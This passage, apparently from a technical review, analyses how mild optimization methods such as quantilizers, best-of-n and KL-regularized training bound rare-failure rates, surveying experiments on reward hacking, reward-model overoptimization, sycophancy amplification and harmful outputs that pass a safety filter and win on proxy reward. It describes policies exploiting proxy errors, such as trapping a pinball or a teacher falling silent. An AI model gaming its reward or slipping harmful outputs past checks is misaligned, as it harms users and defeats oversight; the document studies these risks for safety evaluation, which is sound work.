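Softmax is the method in this experiment most similar to a KL-regularized policy, because both weight choices by an exponential of the score. Everitt and colleagues explain its weakness with a small example in which one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to a corrupt one. Softmax spreads its probability over actions, so it nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. A quantilizer that samples states instead of actions picks each state half the time. The protection therefore depends on whether the base distribution is over actions or states, as well as on how far the agent departs from it.

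The experiment provides very little evidence about rare failures. Each run contains one random choice, so each setting has only 100 random choices despite the million steps. The experiment is designed so that failures happen in 20% to 50% of runs. The harm is also mild, since the worst outcome is earning nothing.

### Three control tasks with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on harder tasks, using recordings of human play as the base policy. In Mountain Car, a car sits between two hills and should reach the finish on the right as fast as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right at each moment. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely.

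Reinforcement learning agents trained on the proxies failed in the expected ways. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded games by proxy reward, kept the top fraction $q$, and trained a neural network to imitate them. The imitation baseline used all the recordings. Quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizer in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger $q$ did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

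Imitation is the more important comparison, because any policy that stays near the demonstrations should beat an agent that falls over. A quantilizer that cannot beat plain imitation adds risk without improving performance.

Only Video Pinball meets the condition for the theorem's guarantee, because its penalty can lower the true reward but never raise it. The one clear success was in Hopper, so it is not evidence for the theorem. The lack of a clear success in Video Pinball does not contradict the theorem, which does not guarantee a gain in true reward.

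A likely reason for the weak results is how few recordings remained:

| Task | Recorded games | Left at q = 0.125 | Left at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | 113 | 9 |
| Hopper | 3,835 | 479 | 38 |
| Video Pinball | 380 | 48 | 4 |

Four games of pinball are very little data for training a deep network. In Video Pinball the proxy reward showed no clear trend as $q$ fell, although a true quantilizer's proxy reward must rise, so the network was probably not quantilizing in any useful sense. The paper's text gives the range of $q$ as 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption of the results figure lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, and the discussion of Hopper relies on 0.01.

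Small samples of demonstrations matter even more for rare failures. Suppose one pinball game in 1,000 contains some disastrous behaviour. There is a 68% chance that none of the 380 recordings contains it and the experiment would miss it. If one recording contains it and scores very highly, that recording becomes one of the four games the network imitates, and its share of the training data rises from 1 in 380 to 1 in 4.

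Carey plots the average hidden loss separately from true and proxy reward, which is closer to what the theorem limits than anything in most later papers. But Carey used only five seeds (independent training runs) per setting. If one trained policy in five had a dangerous habit, none of the five runs would show it about a third of the time. The pinball code already contained a function that detects a ball between the bumpers, so counting the games in which the trick appeared would have taken almost no extra work.

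### Fitted curves of average gold reward

Most later experiments with language models copy the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used 90% of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the average gold reward.

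They plot that average against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n the divergence follows from $n$ alone and is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Two simple curves fit the data:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and change with the size of the proxy model. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the base policy's level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. If, for illustration, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to $n$ of about 150. The average gold reward at that peak is one standard deviation above the base policy's.

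Gao and colleagues chose the shape of the best-of-n curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then ran an experiment with $n$ up to 60,000, and the curve predicted the result well.

Their finding about KL penalties is less encouraging for mild optimization. In reinforcement learning, changing the penalty gave no measurable gain in gold reward at the same distance from the starting policy, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs, so most of their reinforcement learning curves describe plain training stopped at various distances.

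Results for individual questions vary a lot around these averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the paper shows the answer that best-of-n selects at each $n$. At $n = 10$ it selects a sponge, which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. At $n = 100$ it selects a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and at $n = 30{,}000$ a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, which is a harmless example of the errors that gold models make on unusual outputs.

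These curves cannot show a rare failure. Gold rewards are rescaled to have a variance of one, so if one output in 10,000 scored ten standard deviations below the rest, the average would fall by 0.001, far too little to see on a curve that rises and falls by tenths. Gao and colleagues do note that a small, well-targeted change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget, which is how such a failure could arise, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods of optimization. They also do not expect their setup to capture cases where the policy manipulates the proxy, because their models were too weak to do so.

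The experiment used GPT-3 models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters as policies. These models are now outdated, but the experiment's design is much less so.

### What followed, still in averages

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curves to methods that train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. In place of a gold reward model, it uses the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the new policy's answer. The reinforcement learning formula still fits, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in $d$ does about as well. This win rate is a worse measure of rare failures than an average score, because an answer slightly worse than its rival and a ruinous answer both count as one loss.

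Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study how to stop before the peak. They compare ordinary best-of-n with two softer versions. One picks from the $n$ candidates with probabilities that grow exponentially with proxy reward. The other, best-of-Poisson, sets the number of candidates to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$. It comes very close to the ideal KL-regularized policy when the proxy rewards are uniformly distributed. By their formula for its distribution, no output becomes more than $\mu + 1$ times as likely as before, which is the same kind of cap that best-of-n has.

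In the first of two experiments, a small language model wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt, and the experimenters deliberately made the proxy wrong for the highest-scoring few percent. Even when only the top 5% were wrong, the softer method with a well-chosen setting earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once $n$ reached roughly 50. The second experiment copied the gold-model design. Its proxy models were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25% label noise, using four seeds each. Each proxy model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in all. The reported result is the expected true reward as a function of $n$.

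Their algorithm, HedgeTune, then picks the setting at which expected true reward peaks. This is a sensible way to get good answers, but Demski and Garrabrant's warning about tuning $q$ by average reward applies to it too. The supporting theorem, that expected true reward either moves in one direction or has a single turning point, assumes bounded true reward. Khalaf and colleagues also cite Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, who found that a KL penalty can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

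The most recent study in this line is Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. It uses a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and asks how far one may safely optimize given the amount of preference data. "Safely" here means without losing average reward. The proposed law is that the gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL budget in nats. To test the dependence on $M$, they trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of $n$. They then repeated this with the exponential weighting of a KL-regularized policy, calculated on the same responses.

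The fit explains 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels are noiseless and about 95% to 96% when they are noisy. A plain $\log M$ fits almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The exact shape is therefore uncertain, but the data rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

Staying within the recommended KL budget of about $\log(pM)$ doesn't guarantee safety. Here $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ were 0.01, then 300,000 comparisons would give a budget of about 8 nats. Best-of-n reaches that KL at $n$ of about 8,000, where it can make a single output 8,000 times as likely as before. The theory behind the law also effectively rules out disasters by assuming that gold rewards are normally distributed, which gives a response ten standard deviations below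 average a probability of less than one in $10^{22}$.

### An experiment that counted harmful outputs

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, report how often the system selects a harmful output, a rate the other experiments leave out. They study a common setup in which the system draws $n$ responses, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest proxy reward. They focus on failures in which a harmful response passes the safety model and is returned because it has the highest proxy reward.

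Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests and drew 256 responses to each from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and used a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark to judge which of the selected responses were harmful. They stress that the HarmBench classifier is a working criterion, not ground truth.

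The same responses, filter and harm labels gave opposite results with two different reward models:

| | Beaver reward model | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful selections at n = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Harmful selections at n = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Amplification factor | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| At n = 256, only harmful responses passed the filter | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| At n = 256, a harmful response beat a safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% |

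The last two rows show why. Drawing more responses makes it less likely that every response passing the filter is harmful, which by itself lowers the failure rate. But it also raises the reward a response needs to be selected, and with Beaver the harmful responses have the highest reward more often. The cap on best-of-n allowed any failure rate up to 100% here, so it can't be used to predict whether the rate will rise or fall. A failure rate measured with one reward model does not carry over to another, even when everything else stays the same.

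In their toy example, one output in 100 is harmful but passes the filter, and the proxy's errors on those outputs are five times as large as its errors on safe ones. Among outputs that pass, 2.5% are harmful. At $n = 8{,}192$ the system selects a harmful output 99.96% of the time, and average true reward falls from about 0.79 to 0.20. The average clearly shows the problem because nearly every selected output is harmful. With the Beaver model, average reward as judged by GPT-5 mini also got worse as $n$ grew, so averages still reveal failures when the failure rate is near 10%.

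Wachi and colleagues also test a softer alternative, which penalizes the chi-squared divergence from the filtered base policy. This divergence is the average amplification factor over the new policy's own outputs, minus one. If a fraction $\kappa$ of filtered outputs is harmful and the divergence is $\chi^2$, the failure rate is at most

$$\kappa + \sqrt{\chi^2\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

for any $n$. With the Beaver model the softer method stayed closer to the baseline than plain best-of-n did. With Skywork it did worse, selecting harmful responses 8.7% of the time against 6.8%, because there the reward model was pushing in a helpful direction and the penalty weakened the push. The formula is also weak for the failures that matter most. With $\chi^2 = 1$, a failure rate of one in a million could rise to about one in 1,000, an amplification of 1,000.

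All of these failures are common. Every prompt asks for something harmful, so the rates don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. At $n = 256$ the system makes one selection per prompt. The experimenters reshuffled the same 256 responses 100 times, but this added no new selections.

### The rarest failure each experiment could have caught

An experiment with $m$ independent outputs has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure when the failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/m}$, which is close to $3/m$ unless $m$ is very small. The table below applies this formula to each experiment. It assumes that any failure would have been recognized, which is optimistic because a scoring model was the only grader in most of the experiments.

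Each experiment has a smaller sample for the optimized policy than for the base policy. Every draw counts towards the base policy's failure rate, but best-of-n uses $n$ draws to produce one output from the optimized policy. The number of separate selections is therefore the number of prompts times the responses per prompt, divided by $n$. Khalaf and colleagues had about 100,000 selections at $n = 100$, enough to detect a failure rate of one in 34,000. When $n$ equals the number of responses per prompt, there is only one selection per prompt.

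These figures also assume that failures are spread evenly over prompts. If failures occur only on particular prompts, the number of prompts limits how rare a failure the experiment can detect, however many responses it samples for each one. An experiment with 128 prompts will probably miss a failure that only one prompt in 1,000 can trigger.

Even so, the larger pools could say much more about rare failures than their published averages do. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues estimate the average for each $n$ by considering every possible subset of $n$ responses from a pool of $N$. The same calculation gives a failure rate if each response carries a label $f_i$, equal to 1 for a severe failure and 0 otherwise. With responses numbered from lowest to highest proxy reward,

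$$\text{failure rate of best-of-}n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, f_i$$

If the only failure in a pool of 12,600 responses is ranked first, best-of-100 fails on that prompt 0.8% of the time (100/12,600). A failure in the middle of the ranking adds almost nothing to the rate, so graders could skip most of the pool. With best-of-1,000, only one selection in 100,000 comes from below the top 1.2% of responses, so Khalaf and colleagues would need to grade about 115,000 responses out of 10 million.

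| Experiment | Statistic reported | Rarest detectable failure, base policy | Rarest detectable failure, strongest optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | Average true reward and its spread across runs | Known by design (1 tile in 25) | 3% (100 runs) |
| Carey | Average true reward, proxy reward and hidden loss | 0.8%, 0.3% and 0.08% (380, 901 and 3,835 recordings) | 45% of trained policies (5 seeds) |
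| Gao and colleagues | Fitted curve of average gold reward | Number of prompts not stated | Number of prompts not stated |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Expected true reward | 1 in 3.4 million (10 million responses) | 0.4% (800 selections) |
| Aouad and colleagues | Highest average gold reward over all n | 1 in 350,000 (1 million responses) | 2.3% (128 selections) |
| Wachi and colleagues | Rate of harmful selections, and average reward | 1 in 61,000 (183,000 responses) | 0.4% (714 selections) |

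## Calculating how far mild optimization can raise a known failure rate

Most tests contain far more outputs from the base policy than from the optimized one, so the base policy's failure rate, $p$, is often the only one that a tester can measure well. Together with the strength of the optimization, $p$ gives a ceiling on the optimized policy's failure rate. The ceiling depends heavily on what the designer has limited. If the base policy fails once in a million outputs, a quantilizer with a KL divergence of about 1 nat from the base policy fails at most 2.7 times in a million. If the tester knows only that a policy has that KL divergence, the policy could fail almost one time in ten.

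### A ceiling for each method

The simplest case is a cap on probability ratios. If no output becomes more than $t$ times as likely as under the base policy, adding up the probabilities of all the failures gives a failure rate of at most $tp$. For a quantilizer $t$ is $1/q$, by the lemma that Carey proves, so the ceiling is

$$\frac{p}{q}$$

*SPoRt* (2025) applies the same reasoning to control policies that must not break a safety rule, without needing a model of the environment. Its per-step cap of $t$ compounds to $t^T$ over $T$ steps, so the method suits short tasks.

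**Best-of-n** can return a failure only if at least one of the $n$ draws is a failure. That happens with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np$$

whatever the reward model does, and even if outputs tie. The exact formula in Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, gives the left-hand side when the failures outrank everything else, so the ceiling is very nearly reachable for rare failures.

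**The KL-regularized optimum**, in the closed form that Korbak and colleagues derive, multiplies the probability of an output by $\exp(r(x)/\beta)/Z$. The constant $Z$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the base policy's outputs, so it cannot be smaller than the same expression at the lowest possible reward. If $R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards, the ceiling is

$$p\,\exp(R/\beta)$$

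A tighter version of the bound takes almost no computation. $Z$ is also at least $\exp(\bar r/\beta)$, where $\bar r$ is the base policy's average proxy reward, so we can replace $R$ with the gap between the highest possible reward and that average. With scores from 0 to 10 and $\beta = 1$, using the full range bounds the amplification factor at about 22,000. If the base policy averages 6, the tighter version lowers that bound to about 55.

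Sometimes a tester knows only that the policy's KL divergence from the base is at most $K$. To find the ceiling, sort all outputs into failures and everything else. Merging outputs into groups never increases a KL divergence, so a policy with failure rate $a$ must have a divergence of at least

$$\mathrm{kl}(a, p) = a\log\frac{a}{p} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-p}$$

The ceiling is the largest $a$ for which this is at most $K$. There is no simple formula for $a$, but a spreadsheet can find it by trial, and $(K + \log 2)/\log(1/p)$ is an upper bound. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use the same two-outcome calculation in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They searched for text that a reward model scores highly and found a sequence with a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat. Producing it 1% of the time requires a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. By the formula, a limit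 of 1 nat still allows it about once in 1,330 outputs.

For a limit on the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, write $w(x)$ for the ratio $\pi(x)/\pi_0(x)$ and $f(x)$ for a label that is 1 on failures and 0 elsewhere. The rise in the failure rate is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(w-1)(f-p)\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(w-1)^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(f-p)^2]} \;=\; \sqrt{\chi^2\,p(1-p)}$$

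by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-squares. The ceiling is therefore $p + \sqrt{\chi^2\,p(1-p)}$, the formula that Wachi and colleagues apply to filtered outputs.

### Starting from one failure in a million

Consider a base policy that fails on one output in a million. A quantilizer with $q = 0.37$ makes every output it keeps 2.7 times as likely, so its KL divergence from the base policy is 1 nat and it fails at most 2.7 times in a million. Best-of-6 has a KL divergence of at most 0.96 nats and fails at most 6 times in a million. A KL limit of 1 nat with no other constraint allows a failure rate of 9.5%, or 95,000 in a million. A chi-squared limit of 1 allows about 1,000 in a million.

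The table extends the calculation. For each $K$, the quantilizer has $q = e^{-K}$, and best-of-n uses the largest $n$ that the standard KL formula allows (6, 53 and 59,873). The chi-squared limit is the quantilizer's own chi-squared divergence, $e^K - 1$, so at 1 nat it is 1.7 instead of 1.

| Base rate $p$ | KL, nats | Quantilizer | Best-of-n | Any policy within the chi-squared limit | Any policy within the KL limit |
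|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.27% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 2.0% | 5.3% | 14% | 53% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 2.7 in a million | 6 in a million | 0.13% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 3 | 20 in a million | 53 in a million | 0.44% | 26% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 2.2% | 6.0% | 15% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 2.7 in a billion | 6 in a billion | 41 in a million | 5.9% |
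| 1 in a billion | 3 | 20 in a billion | 53 in a billion | 0.014% | 17% |
| 1 in a billion | 10 | 22 in a million | 60 in a million | 0.47% | 52% |

The bare KL ceiling in the last column depends only weakly on the base policy's failure rate. Replacing a base policy that fails once in a million outputs with one that fails once in a billion makes the quantilizer's ceiling a thousand times lower, but at 1 nat the bare KL ceiling only falls from 9.5% to 5.9%. Tightening the KL limit is not a practical fix either. At 0.1 nats, the ceiling for the one-in-a-million policy is still 1.2%. Guaranteeing by KL alone that its failures become no more than ten times as common would require a limit of about 0.000014 nats, which would leave almost no room for optimization.

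### Why the same distance allows such different failure rates

The policy that reaches 9.5% makes the failures 95,000 times as likely as before and every other output about 10% less likely. The log-ratio for the failures is 11.5 nats, but only 9.5% of the policy's outputs are failures, so they contribute 1.09 nats to the average. The other outputs have a small negative log-ratio, which lowers the total to 1.00. Because KL divergence is an average log-ratio, a policy can use its whole KL allowance on a few outputs. A quantilizer cannot do this, since the limit of $1/q$ applies to each output separately.

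A chi-squared limit falls between the two. It averages the ratio itself, so the policy above would have a chi-squared divergence of about 9,000, far above a limit of 1. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that the penalty on the log-ratio grows linearly for KL and exponentially for chi-squared. They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward that contains the same square root of the chi-squared divergence.

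Their experiment with language models is less informative about rare failures because the scores it measured, given here, are averages. The median true reward over five training runs was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 for training with no penalty. Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one, and the gap between them is about half the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). The argument that a chi-squared penalty protects against rare failures therefore depends on the algebra.

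KL-regularized training produces the worst policy allowed by a KL limit if the reward model gives every failure the same high score and everything else the same lower score. For a base rate of one in a million and a final KL of 1 nat, the gap between the two scores has to be about $11.6\beta$, or 5.8 points at $\beta = 0.5$. Whether the ceiling is realistic therefore depends on how the reward model scores failures.

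### The likely failure rate depends on how failures score

These ceilings assume that the proxy reward ranks failures at or near the top. When it ranks them low, optimization makes them rarer. The next table shows the failure rate calculated from a base rate of one in a million, assuming that every failure has the same score, that ordinary scores are normally distributed, and that each method is about 1 nat from the base policy. For the KL-regularized optimum, a distance of 1 nat means that $\beta$ is 0.71 standard deviations of the reward.

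| Score of the failures | Quantilizer, q = 0.37 | Best-of-6 | KL-regularized optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | 0 | almost 0 | 0.02 in a million |
| Average | 0 | 0.19 in a million | 0.37 in a million |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 2.7 in a million | 5.3 in a million | 6.2 in a million |
| 5 standard deviations above average | 2.7 in a million | 6 in a million | 433 in a million |

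Failures with average scores become less common under all three methods. Under best-of-6, failures become more common only if they score higher than about 70% of ordinary outputs. The methods differ most in the last row. Once a failure scores well enough to be selected, a still higher score doesn't change its probability under a quantilizer and barely changes it under best-of-6, but keeps raising it under the KL-regularized optimum.

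*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies why training on human feedback makes models more inclined to agree with their users. It shows that under KL-regularized optimization, any behaviour becomes more common exactly when the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ is higher over outputs with the behaviour than over outputs without it. (The paper writes $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here.) As optimization gets stronger, the highest scores increasingly dominate these averages, so the direction of the effect can reverse.

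In the paper's example, a behaviour looks likely to become more common but then becomes rarer, because a few outputs without it score very highly. The reverse case, where a few failures score very highly, is more dangerous. Suppose all ordinary outputs score 1, while 99% of failures score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. Failures score worse on average, and with $\beta = 1$ their rate falls from 1 in a million to 0.44 in a million. At $\beta = 0.5$ it is 0.68 in a million, but at $\beta = 0.25$ it is 30 in a million. A tester who measured only $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ and concluded that this reward model discourages failures would be wrong at $\beta = 0.25$.

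Measured amplification can also be far below the ceiling, as Wachi and colleagues found with both of their reward models. A tester who has collected some of the base policy's failures can estimate the amplification without running the optimized policy. For a quantilizer, the estimate is the share of failures that rank in the top fraction $q$ of base outputs, divided by $q$. If 3 of 20 failures rank in the top tenth, a 0.1-quantilizer has an estimated amplification of 1.5, against a ceiling of 10. With only 20 failures, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.8. For best-of-n, the tester averages $nF^{n-1}$ over the failures, where $F$ is the fraction of base outputs that score no higher. For the KL-regularized optimum, the estimate is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over failures divided by the average over all outputs. The failures must come from ordinary sampling of the base policy,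 because failures that red-teamers wrote by hand may score quite differently.

There is some evidence that KL divergence predicts failure rates better than the worst case suggests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studies versions of a language model in which fine-tuning suppressed a failure. It extrapolates from the fine-tuned model past the base model, along the difference in their log-probabilities, which should make the failure more common. For six fine-tuned versions of the same base model, with the same prompt and the same failure, the curves of failure rate against KL divergence from the base model roughly coincided over about four orders of magnitude. But the experimenters chose these directions to amplify the failure. A policy trained on a proxy reward moves in whatever direction the reward favours, which may have little to do with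 the failure, so such a curve cannot replace scoring the failures themselves.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer can check a claimed ceiling with a short list of inputs:

- the base failure rate with its upper confidence limit, the prompts behind it and the definition of a failure
- the setting that the deployed system uses ($q$, $n$ or $\beta$)
- the KL divergence for a whole output or episode, measured on the deployed policy
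- the highest and lowest rewards the system can assign, and the base policy's average
- whether the deployed policy follows the method's formula exactly or is a network trained to approximate it

**The formula should use the upper confidence limit on $p$ rather than the observed rate.** If 300,000 base outputs contain no failure, the observed rate is zero, and so is every ceiling calculated from it. The 95% upper limit is about one in 100,000, which gives a ceiling of 27 in a million for the 0.37-quantilizer and 12% for the bare KL bound at 1 nat. An outcome that is truly impossible under the base policy stays impossible at any finite KL, but an ordinary language model gives every possible output a nonzero probability.

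The failure rate must also be measured on the policy that KL is measured from. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), a language model played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, measured from the base model Mixtral. The trained teachers drifted towards saying nothing, because a silent student counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. By the two-outcome formula, 10 nats are enough to make a behaviour certain only if the base policy already does it in at least one in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that real teachers repeatedly fall silent that often. A reviewer who used the rate for human teachers, instead of the rate for Mixtral's model of them, would get a ceiling that is too low.

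A safety filter also changes $p$. Wachi and colleagues separate *contamination*, the harmful outputs that the filter lets through, from the amplification that comes afterwards, and the ceilings limit only the amplification. Suppose one output in a million is a failure that the filter misses, and the filter rejects half of all outputs. The failure rate among the remaining outputs is then two in a million, and this is the value of $p$ to multiply.

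**Inferring $n$ from a measured KL can make the ceiling on the failure rate far too low.** Beirami and colleagues show that the usual formula for best-of-n, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is only an upper limit on the true KL. It is accurate when the base policy rarely produces the same output twice in $n$ draws. With two equally likely answers, the true KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. If there is also a third, ruinous answer that the base policy gives once in a million times and the reward model ranks first, best-of-1,000 returns it about once in 1,000 times, yet the KL is only 0.70 nats. Inferring $n$ from 0.70 with the usual formula gives a value between 4 and 5, and so a ceiling of about 5 in a million.

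Two other mistakes come from treating a figure for part of an output as the figure for the whole. Training code often reports KL per token, and 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens is 10 nats, which could raise a one-in-a-million failure rate to as much as 76%. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to consider the total KL. Likewise, the cap of $np$ is valid only if the system draws $n$ complete outputs and chooses once. Some systems choose the best of $n$ after each block of text, and the cap then grows by a factor of $n$ with every block.

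The calculation needs a reward range that the system enforces, because the highest score in a sample may be below the true maximum. Kwa and colleagues found text that their reward model scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama 2-chat. If 2.24 were the true maximum, the amplification factor would be at most 45 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 190 million at $\beta = 0.1$. But they could not search all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Clipping the reward creates a real maximum, though they warn that it can also distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards gets the same penalty for every loss beyond the clipping limit, however large.

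The ceilings for quantilizers and for the KL-regularized optimum hold for policies that match the formulas exactly, and a trained network only approximates them. When Cohen and colleagues used the standard fixed penalty per token, the penalty either stopped mattering once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy or was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They built a hard budget into the policy instead. If a developer supplies only a value of $\beta$ and a trained network, the reviewer can't be sure that the $\exp(R/\beta)$ ceiling applies and can use only the measured KL divergence, which gives a much weaker ceiling.

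## Where a KL limit leaves rare failures unconstrained

A measured KL divergence limits how often a policy can fail, though that limit may be high. It doesn't limit how much harm the failures do on average, and it is only as reassuring as the base policy it is measured from. Kwa and colleagues show that the average of some quantities can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can stay close to a model of a trusted person and still do things the person never would.

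### Heavy and light tails

The first result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. Write $\bar F(x)$ for the probability that a score or a cost exceeds $x$. Its distribution is *heavy-tailed* if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{sx}\,\bar F(x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, while in a *light-tailed* distribution it falls at least as fast as some exponential curve. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and a draw more than 10 standard deviations above its average occurs about once in $10^{23}$ draws. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, and a draw above 10 occurs about once in 940.

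Whether a distribution has a light or heavy tail matters because the KL divergence needed to make a rare outcome common depends on the logarithm of its original probability. If the probability of an outcome above $x$ is $\bar F(x) = e^{-x}$, which is light-tailed, making outcomes above 2,000 common takes 1,000 nats more than making outcomes above 1,000 common. If $\bar F(x) = x^{-3}$, which is heavy-tailed, it takes only 2.1 nats more.

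### How an average can rise while the KL divergence falls

Kwa and colleagues' first theorem states that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. To construct it, the proof first subtracts the base policy's average from every score, so that the base policy averages zero, then picks a target average $c$ and a threshold $t$ above $c$.

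1. Raise the total probability of outcomes above $t$ to $c/t$ and lower the total for all other outcomes to $1 - c/t$. Keep the relative probabilities within each group.
2. Outcomes above $t$ average more than $t$, so together they add more than $(c/t) \times t = c$ to the new average. The other outcomes still average close to zero, so the new average is at least about $c$.
3. The two-outcome formula gives the KL divergence exactly, because nothing changes within each group. Its only positive term is $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$, which is less than $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$.
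4. Now raise $t$. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ eventually drops below $st$ for any $s$, however small, so the KL divergence drops below $cs$ and tends to zero.

The table shows this calculation with $c = 10$ for the two distributions above, without shifting their averages to zero. From the base policy to the new one, the heavy-tailed average rises from 1.5 to about 16.5, and the light-tailed average rises from 1 to 11.

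| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding $t$ | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a light tail, the same rise in the average requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats at every threshold. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity approaches its base value as the KL divergence goes to zero. For a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation $\sigma$, a limit of $K$ nats allows the average to rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is $0.2\sigma$ at 0.02 nats.

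### What "catastrophic Goodhart" means

Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for a policy whose proxy reward grows without limit while its true utility stays at about the base policy's level. They prove that such policies exist when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and true utility is light-tailed. The policy acts like the base policy nearly all the time but very occasionally picks an output that the reward model enormously overrates. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum post that preceded the paper, notes that such a policy could be difficult to distinguish from the base policy by watching only its actions.

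Despite the name, this outcome wastes optimization, and users get roughly what the base policy would have given them. But it is harmless only if true utility is light-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues assume, so that a tiny KL divergence can't move its average far. Without that assumption, according to the forum post, true utility could even go to minus infinity.

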